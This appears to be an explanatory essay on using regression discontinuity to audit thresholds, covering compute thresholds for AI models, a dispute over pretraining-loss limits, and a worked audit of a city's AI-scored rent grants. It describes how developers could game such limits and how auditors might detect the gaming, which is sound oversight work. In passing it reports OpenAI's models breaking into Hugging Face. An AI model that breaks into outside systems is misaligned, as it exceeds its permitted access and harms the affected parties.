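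To tell whether a lab chose its threshold to fit a model's score, an auditor needs a dated record of the threshold from before the test. Without one, a lab could set each new threshold just above the score of the model it was about to release, and its records would show perfect compliance. An auditor searching those records would find that the threshold kept rising, but that could also happen if the lab had honestly revised its view of the risk.

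### Checking for sorting

The usual check for sorting is a density test, which Justin McCrary introduced in 2008. The researcher divides the running variable into narrow bins, counts the cases in each, fits a smooth line to the counts on each side of the cutoff, and compares the heights of the two lines at the cutoff. McCrary found no jump in the vote shares of candidates for the US House of Representatives, but he found one in House votes on bills, where party leaders can count their supporters beforehand and bring a bill to a vote when they expect it to pass.

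Suppose 100 models fall just below the cutoff and 60 just above it, in equally narrow bands. If each model were equally likely to be on either side, a split at least this uneven would arise about twice in a thousand samples. With 10 models below and 6 above, a split at least this uneven would arise nearly half the time. A small sample can therefore pass the test despite heavy sorting.

The test also assumes that all developers who manipulate their position move in the same direction. Porter and Yu note, following McCrary's argument, that precise control is guaranteed to produce a jump in the density only if manipulation is one-sided. If ten careless developers push their models below 70 to escape review, and ten ambitious ones push theirs above it to advertise how powerful they are, the counts stay equal but the two groups aren't comparable.

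An auditor who doesn't know the cutoff also has to decide where to test for it. Suppose the cutoff is 70 and there are normally 10 models per point on the scale, but developers move 12 models from between 70 and 72 to between 69 and 70. That leaves 22 models in the last point below the cutoff and 4 in the first point above it. A test at 70 would easily detect the sorting. A test at 68 would detect nothing, because there are 10 models on each side. At 69, there are 10 below and 22 above, so the auditor might conclude that developers were trying to get over a threshold. Testing every possible location brings back the problem of false alarms from repeated searching.

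An automated search can make this worse. The LoRD3 program of Herlands and colleagues discards candidate cutoffs where cases pile up on one side. This is sensible for measuring an effect, but an auditor trying to locate a company's threshold may lose the best lead.

### Dropping the nearest cases

The donut-hole test from the HIV study can also remove sorters, which should be among the cases closest to the cutoff. In the example with 12 moved models, leaving out all models within two points of 70 would remove both the pile and the shortage.

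The hole makes the estimate less precise, because the fitted lines have to extend further beyond the data. With ten-point windows, evenly spread models and equal weights, a hole of two points on each side makes the standard error 56 percent larger than with no hole. If the auditor knows the cutoff only to within two points, the hole has to extend four points on each side to be sure of covering the affected range. The standard error is then 2.7 times as large, and the auditor would need about seven times as many models to offset the increase.

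Even a large hole may leave some bias, because dropping the cases nearest the threshold removes the models that developers moved but doesn't restore them to the side they left. If careless developers moved models that would have scored as high as 78, models scoring between 74 and 78 would still come disproportionately from careful developers.

### Using the bunching itself

Tax economists often study bunching itself rather than treat it as a nuisance. They fit a smooth curve to the number of taxpayers at incomes well away from a tax threshold, use the curve to predict how many would be near the threshold without bunching, and compare that prediction with the actual number.

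In the example, the curve would predict ten models per point. The last point below 70 has 12 too many, and the two points above it have 12 too few between them. The auditor can infer that the line is probably at 70, where the excess ends and the shortage begins. The shortage also shows that developers were willing to lower a score by up to about three points to avoid review, which gives the auditor some idea of how burdensome they think review is. But the auditor can't learn from this whether review prevents incidents.

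Cases can pile up for other reasons. Developers may reserve a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of weeks, so several end up with similar compute totals. Scores on a short test can also pile up because they can take only a few values. Measurement errors, in turn, hide real piles. If ten developers stopped just short of 10²⁵ FLOP and public estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, about five of their models would appear to be above the threshold. The developers' own figures would show the pile clearly if they had counted honestly.

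### Bounds on the effect

Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020) instead accept that sorting has occurred, use the jump in the density to estimate how common it is, and work out the smallest and largest effects consistent with the data. They applied the method to unemployment insurance in Brazil, where workers appeared to have sorted around an eligibility rule, and still got informative bounds.

Suppose there are 100 models just below the cutoff and 60 just above it, and half of those below had a serious incident. Developers who don't sort should have about as many models on one side as on the other, so the 60 above the cutoff imply about 60 from such developers below it. Up to 40 of the 100 may therefore belong to sorters. This is more than the number of models that moved across the cutoff, because it includes sorters' models that would have scored below it anyway. In the example with careless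 developers, 25 models moved, but 50 of the 125 below the cutoff belonged to careless developers.

The auditor can't tell which 40 models these are, but can consider the two extremes. If all 40 had an incident, then only 10 of the other 60 did, or 17 percent. If none of the 40 did, 50 of the other 60 must have, or 83 percent. Writing p for the incident rate below the line and s for the sorters' share, the limits are

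lowest rate = (p − s) ÷ (1 − s)
highest rate = p ÷ (1 − s)

with any result below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1.

Suppose 25 percent of the reviewed models just above the line had an incident. This figure needs no correction because the group contains no sorters. The effect of review among non-sorters is then between 25 − 83 = −58 and 25 − 17 = +8 percentage points, whereas the simple comparison would have given −25. The auditor can conclude that review probably doesn't cause many incidents, but not that it prevents any.

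The bounds are much more useful when sorting is rare. If 90 models were above the line instead of 60, the sorters' share would be at most 10 percent, and the incident rate among non-sorters below the line would be between 44 and 56 percent.

These calculations treat the share of sorters as known. With 100 and 60 models on the two sides of the cutoff, the 95 percent interval for that share runs from about 17 to 56 percent, and at 56 percent the bounds on the incident rate run from 0 to 100 percent. If the cutoff is also unknown, the auditor may compare the counts at a point where they happen to be equal. The estimated share is then zero, and the bounds shrink to a single number that may be badly wrong. Taking the widest bounds over every plausible cutoff avoids that error, but those bounds may be too wide to be worth reporting.

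### Products designed to fit under a limit

Nvidia designed an AI chip to fit under a government threshold. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 chip transferred data at exactly that rate. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the government dropped the transfer-rate test and tightened the limits, which then covered the A800.

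This is precise control, since chance plays no part in a chip's specification. Comparing chips just above and just below 600 gigabytes per second would largely mean comparing products for different markets. The case shows that a company will redesign a product to avoid crossing a public threshold when enough sales depend on it, but AI developers may not do the same with training compute, where crossing the threshold brings paperwork and testing rather than the loss of a market.

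They would have ways to do it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four groups of techniques that keep a model's training compute down while preserving or improving its capabilities:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer takes a model that is below the threshold and trains it further, instead of training a larger one from scratch. This avoids the threshold only if the rules don't count the extra compute.
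- **Reusing a model.** A developer uses an existing model to help train a new one, for example by having the new model learn from its outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold.
- **Expanding a model.** A developer enlarges a trained model and continues training, which saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute.
- **Spending more when the model runs.** Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at this stage usually lets a developer use about 100 times less in training.

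The last saving could take a model from 5×10²⁶ FLOP to 5×10²⁴, from well above California's threshold to below the EU's. The figures are rough because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. The counting rules in California and the EU now block some of these methods, but neither covers the compute used to run a model for customers.

### Is a model below the line evidence of avoidance?

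All four techniques are also ordinary ways to save money. A developer that uses them to train a good model will end up with the same compute figure whether it did so because of the law or to cut costs.

In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere, an AI developer with its own interest in how such rules turn out, warned that thresholds could encourage companies to game them instead of reducing risk. But it also described small models that beat much larger ones for reasons unrelated to regulation. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Cohere attributed such gains to cleaner data, better training methods and new model designs.

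Companies may also change how they build models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes AI companies turning from ever larger initial training runs to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while answering. OpenAI's own figures fit that account for a time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that they show little difference in the quality of initial training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. A company that made this change would have stayed at lower training compute for years without any wish to avoid a threshold.

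Avoidance is also a poor explanation for the Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP, because Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold that would cover more of them.

Models can cluster just below a threshold even if labs aren't avoiding it. Epoch AI's June 2025 list had nine models within a factor of three below 10²⁶ and one within a factor of three above it. If both sides had been equally likely, a split this uneven would have occurred only about 2 percent of the time. But the largest training runs had only just reached that scale, so the number of models would have fallen off there even without a rule. California also hadn't yet passed SB 53.

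The timing and shape of the distribution of training compute can help distinguish avoidance from more efficient training. If developers were avoiding a threshold, models should pile up just below it and be scarce just above it, starting around when lawmakers announced the rule, and the pile should move if the threshold moves. More efficient training would lower compute across the whole range, without a special pattern at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. A model at 2×10²⁵ is a weak candidate for avoiding California's 10²⁶ threshold, since its developer could have used nearly five times as much compute and stayed below it.

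The RD estimate is biased if efficient developers are concentrated just below the threshold, whether they got there deliberately or by accident. Their efficiency doesn't bias the estimate if they are spread smoothly across the threshold.

### The dispute over pretraining loss

In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about a threshold on a different running variable, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions and usually a more capable model. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

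Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures and argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. His central proposal, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expected new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.7.

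Under such a limit, a company could avoid the restriction by artificially raising its model's loss. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that changes to training could easily do this without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately crude example. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, and its loss would be infinite because −log 0 is infinite. Auditors would notice that, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions to exist. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data and try to elicit abilities that a company has hidden.

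They also doubt that auditors could always say what counts as gaming. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or change its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Either change could alter the loss and still have a good technical reason.

The tokenizer alone can greatly change a model's loss per token. If a model's total loss on a passage is 91 and the tokenizer divides the passage into 130 tokens, the loss per token is 0.70. With 160 tokens it would be 0.57, and with 110 it would be 0.83, even though the model predicted the passage equally well each time. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, but not the others.

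Kaplan disagrees with Larsen and colleagues less than it may seem, because gaming could be easy for a company and still be visible to an auditor who can inspect its training. An outsider with only the published loss would have little chance of detecting it. Larsen and colleagues support the limit despite its weaknesses, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect that the worst gaming would come to light and that developers could then improve the standard. The limits are only a proposal, so the argument is about what companies could do, not what they have done.

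A company could control its model's loss precisely, because loss falls gradually during pretraining while engineers watch it. They could stop training just before the limit, which is the compliance the limit is meant to produce. But if every developer complied, there would be no models past the limit to compare with. Bunching might show an auditor where the limit was, but RD couldn't estimate the limit's effect.

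A model that is more capable than its loss suggests would not be evidence of gaming either, because, as Kaplan notes, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second main stage of training. 凤凰网科技 reports his comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

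Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how fast this gap grows in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models or would hold under a limit. If it does, a developer that stayed at the limit would still release steadily better models, and an auditor who judged by capability alone would wrongly suspect it of cheating.

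## How should an auditor design the study?

Automated eligibility systems suit RD better than AI model releases do, because they can produce thousands of decisions a year and applicants can rarely control their scores precisely. Suppose a city pays emergency rent grants, and an AI model scores each application from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contains a serious error. Under the published rule, the city immediately pays households whose applications score below 0.70, and a caseworker reviews the rest before payment. Tenants suspect that reviews start at a lower score, and the city agrees to an audit of last year's 20,000 decisions.

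### Before looking at the data

The auditor first has to decide whether to study the location of the cutoff, the effect of crossing it, or both. This audit will study both, to find out whether the city follows its own rule and whether reviews make households more likely to miss their next rent payment.

As with the Chilean schools, the auditor needs the scores used at the time of each decision, even if the city has since rescored old applications with a newer model. The auditor should also ask for applications that households withdrew. If some households give up during a review, leaving out their applications would remove cases from only one side of the cutoff.

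Before opening the data, the auditor should register a plan that names the official cutoff as the first place to test and sets the search range (say 0.50 to 0.90), the bandwidths and the outcome. Choosing among several outcomes afterwards would raise the risk of a false alarm, just as searching many cutoffs does. For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of bias in language models, Facchini fixed an analysis plan earlier on the day the last round of data collection began, but kept it as a dated local document. A public registry is better because outsiders can verify the date.

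### Finding the cutoff

The auditor then plots the share of applications that caseworkers reviewed against the score. With scores spread evenly, each band of 0.01 holds 200 applications. Suppose the share is about 10 percent in every band below 0.65, because the city checks some applications at random. Above 0.65 it is about 80 percent in every band, because staff waive the review for households facing immediate eviction. The graph would have an obvious step at 0.65 and none at 0.70. Plotting the data could also reveal patterns that a search for one jump would misread, such as two steps or a gradual climb. Kowalska and colleagues warn that even a change in how the curve bends can be mistaken for a jump.

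The auditor then sets aside a random half of the households for measuring the effect and uses the other half to test for a jump, starting at 0.70. Lines fitted to applications within 0.04 of that score should give a jump of about zero, plus or minus 11 percentage points. A window of 0.10 would include decisions from both sides of 0.65 and produce a false drop of about 18 points at 0.70.

After finding no jump at 0.70, the auditor tests for one anywhere in the registered range, correcting for the number of possible cutoffs searched, and then locates it. If the city records scores to three decimal places, this half of the data has ten applications at each score. Caseworkers would typically have reviewed one of the ten at 0.649 and eight at 0.650. The search would pick exactly 0.650 about 99 times in 100, so an interval from 0.649 to 0.651 would be cautious.

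The auditor should also report how many households the lower cutoff affected. In the full data, 1,000 households scored from 0.65 up to 0.70, and caseworkers reviewed about 800 of them. If caseworkers had treated these households like those below 0.65, they would have reviewed only about 100. About 700 households therefore waited for a review because the operative cutoff was lower than the official one.

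### Measuring the effect

Before comparing outcomes at 0.65, the auditor checks for sorting and for differences in background there. About 200 households should fall within 0.01 of the cutoff on each side, and a split as uneven as 220 to 180 would arise by chance only about one time in 20. A cluster of households just below 0.70 would suggest that somebody was adjusting applications to meet the published rule.

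Testing background characteristics, such as household size and rent owed, together avoids the false alarms that come from many separate tests. *Designing Discontinuities* (Ferwana, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses a combined index to check comparisons across time zone borders. The rent auditor could use each household's predicted chance of missing a payment as the index, based only on what the city knew before the decision.

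The half of the data that the auditor set aside has about 1,000 households within 0.10 of the cutoff on each side. Suppose 20 percent of households just below 0.65 missed their next rent payment, against 34 percent just above it. The probability of review jumps by 70 points at the cutoff, so the estimated effect of a review is the 14-point difference divided by 0.70, or 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 9 to 31. This estimate applies to households near 0.65 whose review depended on the cutoff. With a few hundred decisions instead of 20,000, splitting the data would make the estimate too imprecise, and a joint model such as LoTTA would be better.

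The auditor should repeat the calculation at nearby cutoffs and with other bandwidths. Moving the cutoff by 0.005 would shrink both jumps by about a fifth, leaving the effect at 20. If small moves changed the answer a lot, the auditor should report the whole range instead of the most convenient figure.

### Breach or innocent explanation?

The data would establish that reviews became much more common at 0.65, but not why. The auditor should show the city this finding, ask for an explanation, and check that explanation against other records.

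| Possible explanation | How to check it | Did the city break its rule? |
|---|---|---|
| An official set the software to 0.65 without authority | Dated history of the software's settings | Yes |
| The software rounds scores to one decimal place, so 0.65 becomes 0.7 | The code, or test applications | Yes, by mistake |
| The city approved 0.65 before the year began but didn't update its website | Dated minutes of the decision | No, but it failed to publish the rule |
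| An authorised fraud pilot reviewed scores from 0.65 to 0.70 | The pilot's approval and dates | No, if the rule allows pilots |
| The city supplied scores from a newer model, which run 0.05 lower | Scores in the original decision letters | No |

The sharpness of the jump is evidence against the last explanation, because a new model would rarely lower every score by the same amount. Rounding is worth checking carefully, since it would put the cutoff at exactly 0.65. If rounding were the cause, the city would not have acted in bad faith, but 700 households would still have waited because of it.

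The wording of the rule matters too. If it only required caseworkers to review applications scoring 0.70 or more, the city might be free to review others. This rule also guarantees immediate payment below 0.70, so an unauthorised cutoff of 0.65 breaks it.

### More direct methods

The auditor could skip most of the statistics if the city let them read the code or a log of its decisions. A setting of 0.65 in the software, or in each logged decision, would identify the automated cutoff. The auditor would still need to confirm that the city was running that version at the time. The code also can't show what caseworkers do with an application after the software flags it, or how a review affects tenants.

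With the city's consent, the auditor can also submit test applications with chosen scores to a copy of the system. Facchini used chosen cases to audit language models that decided whether to invest in a startup. Each comparison used the same pitch and varied only the founder's name and university. To find a cutoff, the auditor varies the score and keeps the rest of the application the same.

Each test can halve the remaining range. With 1,000 possible scores, the auditor starts with a case scored 0.500. The system pays it immediately, so the cutoff must be higher. The system sends the next case, scored 0.750, to review, so the cutoff is no higher than that. The tests then continue at 0.625, 0.688, 0.656, 0.641, 0.648, 0.652, 0.650 and 0.649. After ten cases, the only possible cutoff left is 0.650.

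This works if the system treats identical cases consistently. If the exceptions in last year's records also occurred at random in the tests, all ten answers would indicate the correct side of the cutoff only about 19 percent of the time, and one wrong answer sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. Submitting nine applications at each score and using the majority result would raise the chance of success to about 90 percent, but would take 90 test cases. Test cases also reveal only the present cutoff, so they can't establish what the city did last year.

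A lottery would measure the effect better than either method. The city could decide at random which households scoring between 0.60 and 0.70 get a review. The reviewed and unreviewed households would then be alike on average, so the auditor wouldn't need the continuity assumption, and the estimate would cover the whole band rather than one score. The estimate would also be more precise. With 2,000 households in the band and staff who follow the lottery, the interval around an effect of 20 points would run from about 16 to 24, whereas RD with the same number of households gave 9 to 31.

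A lottery deliberately delays some payments, which the published rule forbids for applications scoring below 0.70. The city could instead hold the lottery among applications scoring just above 0.70 and use it only to waive reviews. Then no household would be worse off than under the rule, although the estimate would apply to slightly riskier applications.

### What access can auditors get?

Auditors of leading AI companies usually have much less access than the city offers here. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions beforehand, that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public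 information from their report.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, each with more access than the last:

| Level | Typical access | Use for checking a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of testing through the company's interface, plus interviews and selected documents | Can reveal a glaring gap between policy and documents, but not between documents and practice |
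| 2 | Several months, with decision records, release checklists, testing logs and compute allocation records | Can confirm that the company followed its release gate in the cases examined |
| 3 | Several years, with authority to examine any system or decision | Can check for undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| 4 | Continuous monitoring, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Can detect deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

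Level 2 is the lowest level that would support the audit described here. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate its cost at $1 million or more. In a sample conclusion they give, an auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". But auditors at this level assume that the records they sample are representative, so an auditor looking for an unofficial cutoff should ask for every decision within a wide range of scores, or draw the sample personally. The auditor would probably still have to take claims about total compute on trust, because reliable compute accounting is part of levels 3 and 4, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible.

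Companies resist giving access to the inside of their models, but an auditor may not always need it. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access each had. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the model's internal workings. A jump at a cutoff is also a difference between averages, so the auditor might do better to bargain for more decision records, though these won't help if the company has falsified them. Goyal and colleagues didn't study cutoffs, however, and they found that internal access helped more when the task was to detect whether a developer had swapped in a model's answer to a different input.

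California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires a company to open its records. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit, and it contains no right of access. A statement on the California Senate website also calls the framework voluntary.

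Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, starting in January 2029. Auditors must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards, where these are within the audit's scope (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). That could include comparing the company's stated gate with the one it uses. Auditors must also disclose any material gaps in their evidence or access, such as having seen only selected decisions.

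Stronger requirements may follow. The Governor of California has ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws, and MLex (2026) quotes an analyst who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". In December 2026, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the Assure Act, which is still a bill, would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

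### When does a finding expire?

A finding that reviews start at 0.65 holds only for one version of the system. If the city updates the AI model and the new scores are 0.05 lower for the same applications, the same cutoff of 0.65 will select the households that 0.70 used to select, and about 1,000 households a year will move to the other side of it. The estimated effect of a review can also change, even with the same model and cutoff. For example, if the city cuts the time a review takes from three weeks to three days, reviews may no longer cause missed payments.

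Facchini shows how quickly this can happen with commercial models. Of four language models in the original September 2025 audit, two had been retired by their providers a year later and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth had kept its name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but about four fifths as much as before. Facchini couldn't determine why it had changed, and ran the audit only once on each date, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

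A bias can change form as well as size. Among startups that DeepSeek's model chose to fund, the advantage for elite founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000 in the newer version, but the gap in the chance of getting any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Similarly, the city could restore the cutoff of 0.70 but start delaying households at a different stage, so a repeat audit should cover the whole decision.

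In New York City, employers can rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini instead proposes repeating audits whenever a model changes and having every response identify the model version that produced it. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that findings state the conditions they depend on and expire when those conditions no longer hold. They suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as release gates, once or twice a year. That seems too infrequent for a numerical cutoff, which someone can change in seconds, unless each change also triggers a check.

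### Which records should a regulator require?

An auditor can't reconstruct a score that nobody saved. AB 1405 makes auditors keep their evidence for ten years, but this is little use if the operator has already deleted its decision log. A regulator that wants to be able to check a gate later should require the operator to keep these records:

| Record | What an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|
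| The exact score used, with the time and the version of the scoring model | Where treatment changes, without errors from rounding or rescoring |
| Every earlier score for the same case | Whether anyone repeated the scoring until the case fell on the preferred side |
| The cutoff in force, and the date, reason and approval for each change | Whether anyone moved the cutoff after seeing a score |
| The action taken, and the reason for any exception | The compliance rate, and who benefits from exceptions |
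| The information available before the decision | Whether cases on the two sides are comparable |
| Later outcomes, collected in the same way for everyone | The effect of crossing the cutoff |

For a deployment gate, the score would be a compute total or a test result. The developer should also record which training stages the compute total includes or which settings it used for the test.

The operator should send the regulator a dated copy of each cutoff before using it. The decision log may contain private information, so the operator could instead send a digital fingerprint of it every day, a short code that would no longer match if somebody altered the log. The regulator could then detect changes without holding the households' data.
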